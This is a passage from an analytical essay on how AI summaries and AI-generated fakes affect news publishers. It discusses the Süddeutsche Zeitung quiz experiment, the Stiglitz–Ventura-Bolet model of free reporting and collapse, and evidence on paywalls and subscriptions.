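The effect faded quickly, from 0.085 extra visits a day in the first five days to 0.063 in the next five and 0.033 in days 16 to 20. After the first five days, these estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, an article for the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, says the effect lasted more than two weeks. It may have, but by then it was too small to measure with confidence.

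The extra visits came from people going directly to the site rather than through social media. Visits to political and economic news rose, but the rise was statistically clear only among people who normally read little about politics. People did not read more about sport. They did not read more about AI either, which suggests that the quiz did more than make them curious about the technology.

Retention, the share of subscribers still paying after a given time, is the result that matters most to a publisher. Five months after the quiz, retention was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group. Roughly 4% of the control group had cancelled, compared with 3% of the AI group, so the quiz seems to have prevented between a quarter and a third of cancellations. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) gave the same estimate in the original working paper.

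That is a surprisingly large effect for a four-minute quiz, but it amounts to only about 35 cancellations, because each group had about 3,000 subscribers whose accounts the researchers could follow. The margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The gap also grew from 0.4 points after two months to 0.7 after three, although the extra visits had faded within weeks. That may be because only 36% of these readers had the standard monthly subscription, and some of the others had to wait months before they could cancel.

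Campante and colleagues estimate that the higher retention would bring the newspaper €456,000 a year, or €1.60 for each of its 285,000 online subscribers. That is a good return on a quiz that cost very little to make, but it would not pay for many reporters.

### Limits of the result

The AI quiz did not change how much people said they would pay for a subscription. The plan registered before the experiment, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), listed preference for subscribing among the main outcomes. The average stated amount was 21.0, and the quiz lowered it by an estimated less than 0.1. The estimate is precise enough to make a rise of more than about 1.3% unlikely. So the experiment does not support the model's prediction that fakes let a trusted outlet charge more.

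Price reports that stated willingness to pay rose by 3.5% among the readers who struggled most with the AI quiz. They also increased their visits more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. But the researchers did not randomly assign who would struggle, and these readers may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how confident they are online. The finding therefore justifies another experiment but does not establish an exception to the average result.

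After the quiz, the estimated change in visits was almost exactly zero for light readers, who averaged about one visit every three days. Heavy readers, who averaged more than 11 visits a day, visited about 2% more often. Concern about misinformation had risen by the same amount in both groups, so concern alone did not bring light readers back to the newspaper. The experiment could easily have missed a 2% rise among people who visit so rarely, but so few extra visits would be worth almost nothing to a publisher.

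The change in attitudes does not seem to have lasted. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the six sources. The estimate for concern was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the original one. Because the sample was different, the survey cannot show how the original participants' views changed, but it provides no evidence that a single quiz changes people's outlook for a year.

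A more basic difficulty in applying the experiment to the argument about AI is that the quiz varied how aware readers were of fakes, not how many they saw. The quiz also came from the newspaper itself. By showing readers how easily pictures can fool them, the newspaper also showed that it took the problem seriously, and readers may have rewarded it for that. People who come across fakes on TikTok get no such message from a publisher. They may turn to a newspaper they trust, but they may also look at less news.

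A second experiment with the same newspaper could help separate these explanations. Its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), describes a trial with about 150,000 subscribers. In late September 2025 the newspaper was to email one group an article on how to spot deepfake videos, with a quiz. A second group would get an email with a link to a different story, and a third would get no email. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of any effect comes simply from hearing from the newspaper. With about 50,000 people in each group, the trial could also detect a much smaller change in cancellations than the first one. The registry lists the trial as completed, but the researchers' presentation of July 2026 does not include its results.

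### Readers who can't recognise the better source

Süddeutsche Zeitung's subscribers had already decided which newspaper to trust. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, studied people without that attachment. They showed 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation, a site where academics write about the news, with either a real agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Some also saw a credit or label stating the picture's source. Participants could then sign up for the site's free weekly newsletter.

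Many participants could not tell the real photograph from the AI image. Without a credit or label, 47.2% thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and 45.8% thought the AI image was. Adding the photographer's credit to the real photograph lowered its figure only to 42.9%. This is very close to what Akerlof's argument assumes, because a publisher that had paid for a real photograph got no more recognition for it than one that had generated an image with AI.

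The type of picture made little difference to sign-ups, which were between 36.5% and 39.3% in every group. But people who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour. Their design can't establish this, because they asked about the image after people had decided on the newsletter, and someone who already disliked the site may have been more likely to suspect it of using AI. If they are right, though, an honest publisher can lose readers because of fakes, even if nobody has faked its work.

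Other studies suggest that many people do not recognise better reporting. Participants in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) generally trusted AI-written news articles as much as human-written ones, and in some cases more, particularly when the text contained toxic language. In *Pink slime alert*, Harvey reports on a Yale study of websites that imitate local newspapers, with names such as Detroit City Wire. These sites publish mostly algorithmically generated articles, often to promote a political agenda. Almost half of the study's readers preferred them to traditional sites.

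Warnings about fakes can also make people doubt accurate news. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) tested whether people given information about generative AI could tell genuine online news from false news, and whether they became more inclined to think that news in general was false. According to the study's subtitle, the information "decreases believability of news". *It's All Fake News* (2025), by Rasul, Oh and others, describes an experiment with 637 people in the United States. When participants perceived misinformation in traditional and social media news, they intended to consume less news of every kind, including news from AI.

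The two experiments raised different doubts, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the one in Munich. Rasul and colleagues studied doubts about the news media, whereas the German quiz raised doubts about pictures that could have come from anywhere. In the model, a reader who thinks that newspapers also spread falsehoods assigns them an α close to 1, and fakes then lower demand for newspapers too. The studies also measured different things. Readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung reported less trust and then visited more often, so people's stated intentions may be a poor guide to their behavior.

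### Keeping subscribers and winning new ones

The evidence that fakes help a trusted outlet is mostly about keeping subscribers rather than gaining new ones. Only 1,004 of the people who took the German quizzes were not already subscribers, or about 500 in each group. If 1% of them would have subscribed anyway, that would be five people per group, and even a doubling from five to ten would be hard to distinguish from luck.

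A lower cancellation rate can raise a newspaper's subscriber total substantially. If a newspaper gains 2,000 subscribers a month and 1% of its subscribers cancel each month, the total settles at 2,000 ÷ 0.01 = 200,000. If cancellations fell to 0.7%, a drop of nearly a third like the one in the experiment, the total would rise towards 286,000. Alternatively, the newspaper could gain 30% fewer subscribers a month, perhaps because fewer people arrive from search, and still keep its 200,000. By reducing cancellations, fakes could make up for some of the damage from machine summaries. But the lower rate would have to last for years, and the experiment tracked the effect of a single quiz for months.

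To win new subscribers, by contrast, a publisher has to persuade people who may never have read it that its checking is worth paying for, and these people are the most likely to confuse it with an imitation. The most encouraging evidence comes from Huber and co-authors (2024), who found that people overestimate their ability to spot fake news. In a randomised trial, telling participants how easily fake news fooled them made them willing to pay more for a fact-checking service. This suggests that some people would pay for help once they knew they needed it. But the result may not apply to newspapers, because a subscription also includes much that people can get free elsewhere. In Munich, a similar lesson did not raise what readers said they would pay.

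The second step holds up reasonably well for a newspaper that already has a paywall and loyal subscribers. A free site that put up a paywall would have no existing subscribers to keep, so it would depend on new ones, and there is little evidence so far that fakes would bring them in.

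## What happens to reporting that stays free

A publisher that doesn't charge readers depends on their visits for income. Machine summaries take some of those visits, and easily made fakes compete for the rest. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, an economist and a doctoral student at Columbia University, built a mathematical model of how these two pressures together affect reporting. Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize for work on markets in which some people know more than others. In their model, free reporting shrinks as intermediaries take more attention, and past a certain point it disappears. The mechanism is plausible, but they did not estimate how close that point is.

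### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

The model builds on a paradox about financial markets that Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman published in 1980. Suppose it costs a trader $10,000 to find out whether a mining company has struck copper. The trader recovers the money by buying shares before the price rises. But if the share price instantly reflected everything anyone knew, other traders could learn about the copper for free by looking at the price. Nobody would pay for the research, so the price would have no research to reflect. Stiglitz told Gioino (2026), in *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade*, that his work with Ventura-Bolet extends this paradox to AI.

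A publisher's head start brings it readers, who must visit its site to get the story. If machine summaries immediately gave everyone the full content of every report, the publisher would get no visits and would have no commercial reason to investigate anything. Information would spread with perfect efficiency, but people would have only the information that cost nothing to gather, which in news might mean press releases and eyewitness posts.

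### How the model works

Each publisher in the model decides how much true and false content to produce. Readers pay nothing, and publishers earn advertising money in proportion to the time readers spend with them. Four quantities matter most:

- λ (lambda) is the share of readers' attention that intermediaries such as chatbots keep for themselves. Publishers get the remaining 1 − λ.
- γ (gamma) is the efficiency with which information reaches people once somebody has produced it.
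- θ (theta) is the cost of a false report relative to a true one. At θ = 0.3, a lie costs 30% as much as the truth.
- ω (omega) is the share of readers who can recognise lies. The model assumes they do so perfectly and at no cost, while everyone else can't do it at all.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to raise λ and γ and to lower θ. They are less sure about ω, because AI helps people both disguise and detect lies, but they presume that it helps more with disguising them.

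The time readers spend on news grows with the amount of new content raised to the power σ, which is less than 1. At σ = 0.5, doubling the content increases reading time by only 41%, so each report gets less attention. A publisher's costs grow with its output raised to the power ε, which is more than 1. At ε = 1.5, doubling output multiplies those costs by 2.8.

### When lies pay

If every other publisher is honest and all readers value new information equally, a false report earns nothing from the share of readers, ω, who recognise it. It therefore brings in only 1 − ω times as much as a true report. It costs θ times as much to produce, so lying pays if θ is less than 1 − ω. For example, when 60% of readers can recognise lies, a false report earns 40% of what a true one earns. It is worth producing if it costs 30% as much as a true report, but not if it costs 50% as much.

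The general version allows the two groups of readers to value new information differently. Write *v*ᵢ for its value to those who recognise lies and *v*ᵤ for its value to those who don't, and let

*K* = ω*v*ᵢθ / ((1 − ω)*v*ᵤ(1 − θ)).

The model's first proposition is that if *K* is greater than 1, publishers produce only true reports. The amount they produce is

*T* = ((1 − λ)*V* / *c*)^(1/(ε − σ)),

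where *c* is the general level of costs and *V* = ω*v*ᵢ + (1 − ω)*v*ᵤ is the average value of new information to readers. So there is more reporting when readers value it more, when it costs less, and when intermediaries keep less of the attention.

The other proposition covers a *K* of 1 or less. Publishers then produce some false content, which makes up a share

*P* = 1 − *K*^(1/(1 − σ))

of everything new. The amount of true reporting becomes

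*T* = (1 − *P*) × ((1 − λ)*W* / (*cS*))^(1/(ε − σ)),

where *W* = ω*v*ᵢ(1 − *P*)^(σ − 1) + (1 − ω)*v*ᵤ and *S* = (1 − *P*(1 − θ))^(ε − 1). *W* is higher than *V* because true reports earn more when they are scarce, and *S* allows for the lower cost of lies.

Lies don't take over completely, because readers who recognise them concentrate on the true reports that remain. With equal values, σ = 0.5, ω = 0.6 and θ = 0.3, *K* is about 0.64, so *P* is 1 − 0.64², or about 59%. At that point a true report both earns and costs 3.3 times as much as a false one, so publishers have no reason to switch between them.

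The table also assumes that ε = 1.5 and that the value and cost of new information stay fixed. It sets the amount of true reporting at 100 when lies don't pay and λ is 0.2.

| Relative cost of a lie (θ) | False share of new content | True reports, λ = 0.2 | True reports, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 100 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 72 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 31 | 24 |

When false reports cost less to make, publishers produce fewer true reports as well as more false ones. At θ = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, they produce 102 false reports and 72 true ones. The false reports take up time that the other 40% of readers would otherwise have spent on true ones. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts publishers' share of attention from 0.8 to 0.6, and reporting falls by a quarter. Cheaper false reports and the loss of attention together cut reporting by almost half.

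λ does not appear in the formula for *P*. Machine summaries therefore reduce true and false content by the same proportion, because a site that publishes lies for advertising money needs visits too. This is probably too optimistic about propaganda. The people behind the fake Le Point article that appeared in Google's AI Overviews presumably wanted readers to believe it, and a summary could achieve that without a single visit to their site. If some liars don't depend on visits, a higher λ hurts honest publishers more, and the false share rises.

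### How free reporting could collapse

The value and cost of new reporting also depend on how much reliable information already exists. A reporter investigating a bank can work faster and more cheaply with ten years of earlier coverage to draw on, and readers who know something about the bank get more out of the story. But once a great deal of information exists, the easy stories are gone and each new one adds less. In the model, the ratio of value to cost, *v*/*c*, therefore rises at first and later falls as the stock of true information, *Q*, grows.

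Information also goes out of date, at a rate δ. Free reporting can survive only if there is some level of *Q* at which new reports arrive faster than old ones lose their relevance:

((1 − λ)*v* / *c*)^(1/(ε − σ)) > δ*Q*.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet drew their charts using an illustrative curve for *v*/*c*, with no lies and γ set to 1. Solving the model with that curve gives the results below, in arbitrary units. If the stock falls below the tipping point, it keeps shrinking until nothing is left.

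| Attention kept by intermediaries (λ) | Stock in the long run | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.51 | 0 | none |

As λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the stock of reporting falls by 19%. This is slightly less than the quarter in the simpler calculation, because reporting becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. The stock falls by another 30% by λ = 0.5, and just above that no reporting survives. The system also becomes fragile well before it collapses. A recession would have to destroy three-quarters of the stock to start an irreversible decline at λ = 0.2, but at λ = 0.5 a loss of about 10% would be enough, even if the recession soon ended.

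More accurate AI makes collapse more likely because errors currently send some readers back to the source. The Reuters Institute found that some people click through from chatbots to check the answer. In *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information…"*, Li (2025), an economist at the University of British Columbia, calls this a brake that weakens as accuracy improves. If AI became so reliable that readers never needed the original, λ would approach 1 and publishers would earn nothing from readers' visits.

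AI companies would then have less to summarise, which should worry them as well. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that a monopolist would have a reason to leave publishers enough attention to survive. Several competing companies might not, because a company that left publishers more attention would bear the whole loss while its rivals shared the benefit. The model doesn't include these decisions and takes λ as given.

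Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, using a model of human effort rather than publishers' income. In their model, if people readily cut back their effort when AI helps them, and its recommendations exceed a certain accuracy, general knowledge eventually vanishes even though each person still gets good advice. Society is best off in the model with AI of intermediate accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people know, by contrast, always help and make a collapse less likely.

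### The gain from better access

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are less certain how pooling and spreading information more efficiently (a higher γ) affects reporting. It makes reporting cheaper but also makes being first less valuable, so the amount of reporting could rise or fall. They suggest measuring the information available to a typical reader as γ*Q*, the stock of information (*Q*) multiplied by the ease of reaching it (γ). When γ rises, readers benefit at once, while any loss of reporting appears only gradually, so people's early enthusiasm for AI answers is poor evidence of AI's long-run effect.

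In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's illustration, γ rises from 1 to 1.4 while λ stays at 0.2, so readers can immediately draw on 40% more information. The stock then shrinks by 16%, from 6.2 to 5.2, which leaves readers 18% better informed than at the start. They also sketch a case in which readers end up worse off, but it requires a larger loss of reporting than in this illustration.

Li asks for a threshold that separates the cases where AI helps from those where it harms, and for at least a rough calibration, because readers of the paper can't otherwise tell how large the effects might be. The illustrative curve yields a simple threshold. In the long run, the reporting that readers can draw on depends only on (1 − λ)γ, so they gain if access improves by a larger factor than publishers' share of attention shrinks. With γ at 1.4, they are better off than before as long as λ stays below about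 0.43.

AI Overviews remove an estimated 5% to 15% of clicks. If publishers lost attention in roughly the same proportion, γ would have to rise by about 5% at the low end and 18% at the high end to leave readers as well informed as before. Machine summaries may well improve access by that much for someone who used to open three articles to find one fact. If access did not improve at all, publishers starting from λ = 0.2 would have to lose about 38% of their attention before collapse. That is far more than AI Overviews alone seem to have taken, but Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose the curve to illustrate the mechanism, and a different curve would move the point of collapse.

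### What the follow-up adds

The two economists developed the argument in *Information in the Age of AI: Challenges and Solutions*, an essay published in December 2025 in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*. The essay distinguishes a state in which only truth survives, a mixed state and a collapse. In an interview about it, Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz said society is in the mixed state, with plenty of good information and "a lot of garbage". Ventura-Bolet worried that the underlying forces point towards a state with only lies. Both views are judgements, because there is no agreed way to measure θ or ω.

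Ventura-Bolet also argued that verifying will always be harder than misleading unless each person has an unbiased AI agent that reads everything alongside them. In the model, such an agent would raise ω. If it also read in place of its owner, it would raise λ too, and could then protect readers from lies while cutting off the income of the newsrooms it relied on.

*AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet, 2026), a newspaper article that summarises the research, describes a feedback effect that the 2025 equations leave out. AI answers depend on human reporting, so they get worse when the reporting does. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet see a danger in AI that can take publishers' income but cannot yet do their investigations. They think people are still better at investigative work, though that advantage may narrow.

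This feedback could also limit the damage. If answers became noticeably worse, some readers would go back to publishers and λ would fall. But Stiglitz told Gioino that users may believe they are getting "highly processed information" when the AI is only reprocessing garbage. A chatbot's prose can stay just as fluent when its sources get worse, so readers may not notice and return in time.

### Duplicate stories and reputations

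Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume in their model that no two publishers produce the same information, but many publishers often carry the same facts. If newsrooms responded to lower income by rewriting fewer of each other's stories, the public might lose very few facts from a 25% cut in output. If they cut investigations instead, the public could lose much more than the model implies.

The model also leaves out reputation. It assumes that a publisher's profits next year don't depend on what it publishes today, so the publisher can lie without losing future readers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say that adding reputation might be an important extension, and they cite the Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment, in which a reminder about fakes made subscribers less likely to cancel.

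A reputation adds to the cost of lying. Suppose that a false report costs 0.3 as much as a true one to produce, but also loses the publisher future income worth another 0.2. Its full cost is then 0.5, and with ω at 0.6 the publisher is better off telling the truth. An anonymous website has no future income to lose, so its cost stays at 0.3. Honest, well-known publishers would probably exist alongside dishonest, disposable ones. Readers who could tell them apart could avoid most lies without checking individual reports.

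Li suggests letting readers in the model decide whether checking is worth the time and money, instead of fixing ω. AI could make checking cheaper, but its errors would make the results less reliable. Li also notes that AI lets people aim lies at the readers most likely to believe them, including some who would normally be well informed. The 2025 model can't capture that because it assumes readers who can recognise lies are never fooled.

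### Adding subscriptions

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also left out subscriptions, because they thought discussing the limitations of subscriptions would go beyond the paper. This is the most important omission for the argument about paywalls, since the model can show free reporting struggling but not whether charging readers would save it.

Subscriptions would make income less sensitive to λ. Suppose a publisher gets 60% of its income from subscribers who keep paying however often they visit, and the rest from advertising. If it loses a quarter of its visits, its income falls by 10%. If output falls in line with income, it still produces 90 reports for every 100 it produced before, while a free publisher would produce 75. Subscriptions would therefore make a collapse less likely.

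But everyone can read the 75 free reports, while only subscribers can read the 90 paywalled ones. People who don't subscribe would be as well informed as under the free publisher only if the substance of about 83% of the paywalled reports reached them some other way. In the model, a paywall protects *Q* by lowering γ for people who don't subscribe.

Paywalls could also change the mix of true and false content on free sites. Suppose again that ω is 0.6 and θ is 0.5, so lies aren't worth producing. If 30% of all readers subscribe and stop reading free news, and all of them can recognise lies, the share of remaining readers who can do so falls from 60% to 43%. A lie on a free site now earns 57% as much as a true report and costs 50% as much to produce, so publishers start producing lies. With σ = 0.5, false content grows from nothing to 44% of new content on free sites, even though AI has not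 made lies any cheaper. This figure accounts for the extra attention that true reports attract when they are scarce.

This result depends heavily on who subscribes. If subscribers were no better than other people at recognising lies, their departure would not change the mix of readers on free sites. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's readers were barely better than chance at spotting AI pictures, but their ability to choose a reliable newspaper may be more useful. The number of subscribers also matters. Even if all of them could recognise lies, free sites in this example would stay honest until more than a fifth of all readers had left for paywalled sites.

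## When a publisher earns more by charging

A publisher that loses visits from search can stay free and earn less, or charge its remaining readers. The third step of the argument depends on the assumption that charging will earn more. That is true when a paywall brings in more subscription income than the site loses in advertising from the readers it turns away. Machine summaries reduce both amounts, so they can make charging either more or less profitable than staying free.

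### A worked example

A free site with a million visits a month, each worth 2 cents in advertising, would earn $20,000 a month. If a paywall turned away 60% of those visits and brought in 1,000 subscribers at $10 a month, the site would lose $12,000 in advertising and gain $10,000 in subscriptions, so it should stay free. Each subscriber would make up for 500 lost visits, but the site would lose 600 visits for every subscriber it gained.

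Now suppose machine summaries reduce visits by 30%. The free site then earns $14,000. A paywall would cost it only $8,400 in advertising, because it has fewer visits to lose, so charging earns more if 1,000 people would still subscribe. If subscribers also fall by 30%, to 700, staying free earns more.

| Monthly income | Free site | Site with a paywall |
|---|---|---|
| Before summaries | $20,000 | $18,000 |
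| Visits fall 30%, subscribers stay at 1,000 | $14,000 | $15,600 |
| Visits fall 30%, subscribers fall to 700 | $14,000 | $12,600 |

With 840 subscribers the two options earn the same, so charging wins here if summaries cost the site less than 16% of its potential subscribers. More generally, let *A* be the advertising income that a wall would have cost before summaries, and *S* the subscription income it would have brought in. If summaries remove a share *m* of the visits and a share *n* of the subscribers, the wall pays when

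(1 − *n*)*S* > (1 − *m*)*A*.

If *n* equals *m*, summaries don't change the decision. They strengthen the case for a paywall only where subscriptions depend less on passing visitors than advertising does. With or without a paywall, the site earns less than its original $20,000, so a publisher that begins charging after losing traffic may only be limiting its losses.

Competitors affect the calculation too. If other sites started charging and this one could then attract more than 1,200 subscribers, it would earn more by charging, even without summaries. But a site that stayed free might gain readers the others had turned away, which gives the last free site in a market a good reason to stay free.

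### What paywalls cost in visits

In July 2010 the American newspaper group Gannett tested hard paywalls at three local papers, in Utah, South Carolina and Florida. Online access cost $9.95 a month or $2 a day, and print subscribers got it free. Chiou and Tucker (2013), in *Paywalls and the Demand for News*, compared the three sites with 76 other Gannett sites for two months before and two months after the change. Visits fell by 51% relative to the other sites, and by 99% among readers aged 18 to 24. The loss is close to the 60% in the example, though three papers over two months are weak evidence for a general rule.

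Larger studies have found smaller losses. *Paywalls* (Ang, Moorthy and colleagues, 2026) compared 869 American daily newspapers that introduced a paywall with 146 that had not done so by 2020. A year after a paper introduced its paywall, people spent about 30% less time on its site than they otherwise would have. Estimates of the loss ranged from 15% to 40%, depending on the measure of readership and the comparison used. *Political Effects of Newspaper Paywalls* (Streyczek, 2025) found that page views at large American newspapers fell by 25% to 30%, mostly within two months, and did not recover. *Paywalls and the Demand for Online News* (Steen, Skjeret and Wyndham) found even smaller losses in Norway, of 3% to 4% at first and 9% to 11% in the long run.

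The type of wall probably explains much of the difference from Gannett's test. About 80% of the walls that Ang and colleagues studied were meters, which typically allowed 5 to 15 free articles a month. Google encouraged meters. Streyczek notes that until late 2017, Google ranked news sites lower in search results unless they gave each visitor at least three free articles a month. Many readers also got around the meter by clearing their browser data or following links from search engines and social media.

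If a paywall turned away only 30% of visits in the worked example, 600 subscribers would cover the loss. But a looser paywall gives people less reason to subscribe, so a publisher cannot simply combine Gannett's number of subscribers with Norway's loss of visits.

In a more recent case resembling Gannett's, Business Insider, an American business news site, put up what a report quoted by Talking Biz News calls a "stiff paywall". Its visits fell 38%, from 104 million in September 2024 to 64.4 million a year later. Google was showing AI Overviews throughout that year, so the paywall may not account for the whole drop. Likewise, when people blame AI for lost traffic at publishers that have tightened their paywalls, the paywalls may account for some of the loss.

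How well a paywall works also depends on what the newspaper publishes. In *Newspapers' Content Policy and the Effect of Paywalls on Pageviews*, Kim, Song and Kim studied 42 newspapers and found that those with a larger share of politics, business, sports and general social news tended to do better with a paywall.

Advertising revenue can also fall by more than the number of visitors. *Paywalls* (Pattabhiramaiah, Sriram and Manchanda, 2018) estimates that the New York Times lost 16.8% of its unique visitors when it introduced its meter in March 2011. The meter mainly reduced reading by heavy users, who had been viewing the most pages and therefore the most advertisements. An earlier draft, summarised by MSI, put the loss of advertising revenue at 48%, but its other estimates differ from those in the later draft.

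However, the paywall raised print readership by 1% to 4%, apparently because a print subscription included free access to the site. That was valuable in 2011, when print still earned far more than the web, but it doesn't help a site that has never had a print edition.

### What paywalls bring in

The New York Times has used this rule both to drop a paywall and to bring one back. In 2007 it scrapped TimesSelect, an earlier paywall for its columnists and archive. According to *New York Times takes down pay wall*, 227,000 people were paying $49.95 a year or $7.95 a month for it. Even if all of them paid the cheaper annual rate, the newspaper was giving up about $11 million a year, hoping to earn more from advertising by attracting more page views. It was charging again less than four years later.

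Few studies measure both the advertising lost and the subscriptions gained. *Digital Paywall Design* (Aral and Dhillon, 2020) measures both for a change to the New York Times app in June 2013. Until then, people without a subscription could read as much as they liked, but only from the top news and video sections. Afterwards they could read three articles a day from any section. People installed the update on different days, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of the news itself. Total reading fell by 9.9% and subscriptions rose by 31% over the seven months of the study. The newspaper gained more than $230,000 after subtracting the lost advertising.

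This was a change to an existing paywall at one of the best-known newspapers in the world, so it is weak evidence on whether a free local site should start charging. The new rules were also more generous in one respect, because they opened every section. Aral and Dhillon found that letting readers choose their free articles from the whole newspaper worked better than restricting them to a few sections, which makes sense if readers need to see what they would be paying for.

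The New York Times later ran a randomised trial, described in *Reading Readers*, in which showing people more requests to subscribe increased subscriptions but reduced page views. Like The Wall Street Journal, the Times now uses software to adjust its paywall to each reader, in effect applying the rule to one person at a time.

Results elsewhere vary widely. The consultancy Mather Economics, whose figures appear in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, tracks hundreds of news organisations. Digital subscriber numbers have grown by 77% among the top tenth, while the median publisher has seen no growth. The median publisher's digital subscription revenue still rose by about 35% over the same period, so it was presumably earning more from each subscriber. It can't keep doing that indefinitely without new subscribers.

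### Do subscribers come from passing visitors?

The result of the worked example depends on whether subscriptions fall along with visits. *What do news readers want?* (Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman, 2026) provides the best evidence, using four years of records, from 2020 to 2023, from a daily newspaper in a large American city. The newspaper let people read two to four articles in a 30- or 60-day period before showing them a paywall. The paywall stopped readers more than 55 million times.

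The researchers divided non-subscribers' visits into three groups by how much each person had read recently. The least engaged readers made about half of the visits, a middle group made 28% and the most engaged made 22%. When they reached the paywall, readers in the middle group were 69 times as likely to subscribe as the least engaged, and the most engaged were 105 times as likely.

If all three groups had hit the paywall equally often, the least engaged half of visits would have produced only about 1% of the subscriptions sold at the paywall. The true share was probably lower, because people who read little seldom reach the limit. These readers also made up a larger share of the audience for the most popular articles, and people who hit the paywall on those articles were less likely to subscribe.

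Suppose the same figures apply to the worked example, and the 30% of visits lost to summaries all come from the least engaged readers. The site would lose fewer than ten of its 1,000 potential subscribers, and charging would clearly be the better choice. Many of the visits that summaries replace probably do come from such readers, since someone who wants a single fact from a search engine may not care which newspaper supplies it.

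That calculation holds only in the short run. Some of today's regular readers first found the newspaper through a search. Martin and colleagues treat each visit separately, so their model does not show how many passing visitors later become regulars.

A new paywall might quickly sign up 1,000 people who already read the site often. If 5% of them cancel each month, the site needs 50 new subscribers a month to replace them. If the site has 30% fewer visitors and therefore gains only 35, the total will gradually fall towards 700. After about 15 months it will fall below 840, the level below which charging is no longer worthwhile. A publisher that looked only at its first year of subscriptions could wrongly conclude that the paywall had worked.

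The total would also fall faster if the publisher counted people on trial offers as full subscribers. At the newspaper that Martin and colleagues studied, only about half of new subscribers stayed for at least a month after their introductory offer ended, when the price usually rose sharply. A little over a quarter were still subscribed six months after the offer ended.

Mather Economics also told Digiday that visitors from search become subscribers at about three times the rate of visitors from Google Discover. A publisher that replaces lost search visits with the same number from Discover will therefore still lose potential subscribers.

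This may already be happening. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 17% of people across 20 richer countries in the 2026 Digital News Report paid for online news, one percentage point fewer than a year earlier. The Reuters Institute attributed the stagnation partly to declining use of publishers' own sites and apps, which it described as "shrinking the top of the subscription funnel". That use has been falling since 2021, so AI summaries can explain only part of the decline.

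The largest newspapers seem to be exceptions. Visits to the New York Times fell by 9.4% over the 12 months Digiday examined, yet its subscriptions grew faster than before. It can sell games and recipes to people who come to it directly, and it is well known enough to attract subscribers without much help from search engines.

Charging may earn a publisher more than advertising but still not enough to pay for additional journalists. Martin and colleagues estimated how much digital subscription revenue the newspaper would gain by hiring one more journalist on each beat. Health reporters would come closest to covering their salaries, but no beat would break even. The estimate leaves out advertising and print income, which would narrow the gap.

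### How many sites charge

The best counts of paywalls over time cover American newspapers. Streyczek found that only five of the 100 largest had introduced a lasting paywall before 2010. Another 72 did so between 2010 and 2016, and 14 more by 2021, for a total of 91. Ang and colleagues found that the share of Americans whose main local newspaper had a paywall rose from under 2% in 2006 to over 90% in 2020.

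Paywalls also became more common at European newspapers. Among leading newspapers in the United States and several European countries, the share with some kind of paywall rose from about 64% in 2017 to 69% in 2019, according to Reuters Institute research reported by Statista. Seale, describing the same research, writes that most news outlets of all kinds were still free.

Most large American newspapers had therefore put up paywalls before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so AI summaries cannot have caused the main shift. None of these counts goes beyond 2021. Later evidence is mostly individual announcements, such as those by Vox, The Verge, CNN and Reuters that Morrison cited, and small samples like the 35 publishers in the FT Strategies study. A better test of AI's effect would be to count how many sites that were free in 2022 now charge, and how many newspapers with loose metered paywalls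 have replaced them with stricter ones.

More paywalls have not reliably produced more paying readers. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 74% of Americans ran into paywalls at least sometimes when looking for news, but only 17% had paid for any in the past year. In 2026, the Reuters Institute put the share of Americans paying for online news at 16%, down four percentage points in a year.

Ireland offers some support for the idea that publishers gain when their rivals charge too. All four of its major quality newspapers adopted paywalls over the past decade, and the share of people paying for online news has risen by ten percentage points since 2020, to 22%. Tobitt reports that in most countries the share seems to stay between 10% and 20%. Australia's share rose by nearly as much as Ireland's, so the Irish increase may also have had causes other than the newspapers' decisions.

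### Publishers' plans and the return of registration walls

News executives say they are focusing on subscriptions, but few are giving up on advertising. The Reuters Institute surveyed 280 digital leaders from 51 countries and territories for its *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), and 76% called subscriptions and membership an important revenue focus. Display advertising followed at 68%, and advertising designed to resemble articles at 64%. The institute chose the participants for their positions rather than at random.

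The same executives expected visits from search to fall by 43% over three years, and about a fifth expected to lose more than 75%. Many planned to produce more original investigations and less general news and practical advice. This roughly matches the model by Martin and colleagues, in which a newspaper that wanted subscriptions would move staff from entertainment to local news, while one that wanted as many visits as possible would do the opposite.

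Publishers are again trying registration walls, which require readers to create an account but not to pay. Guaglione reported that The Verge planned its October 2026 test partly for visitors from what Esther Cohen, its director of audience and subscriptions, called "lower converting but high traffic sources". These visitors are unlikely to subscribe straight away, but an account gives the publisher a way to bring them back without relying on Google. The Verge was considering whether to require an account from a percentage of all visitors or only from people arriving through particular channels.

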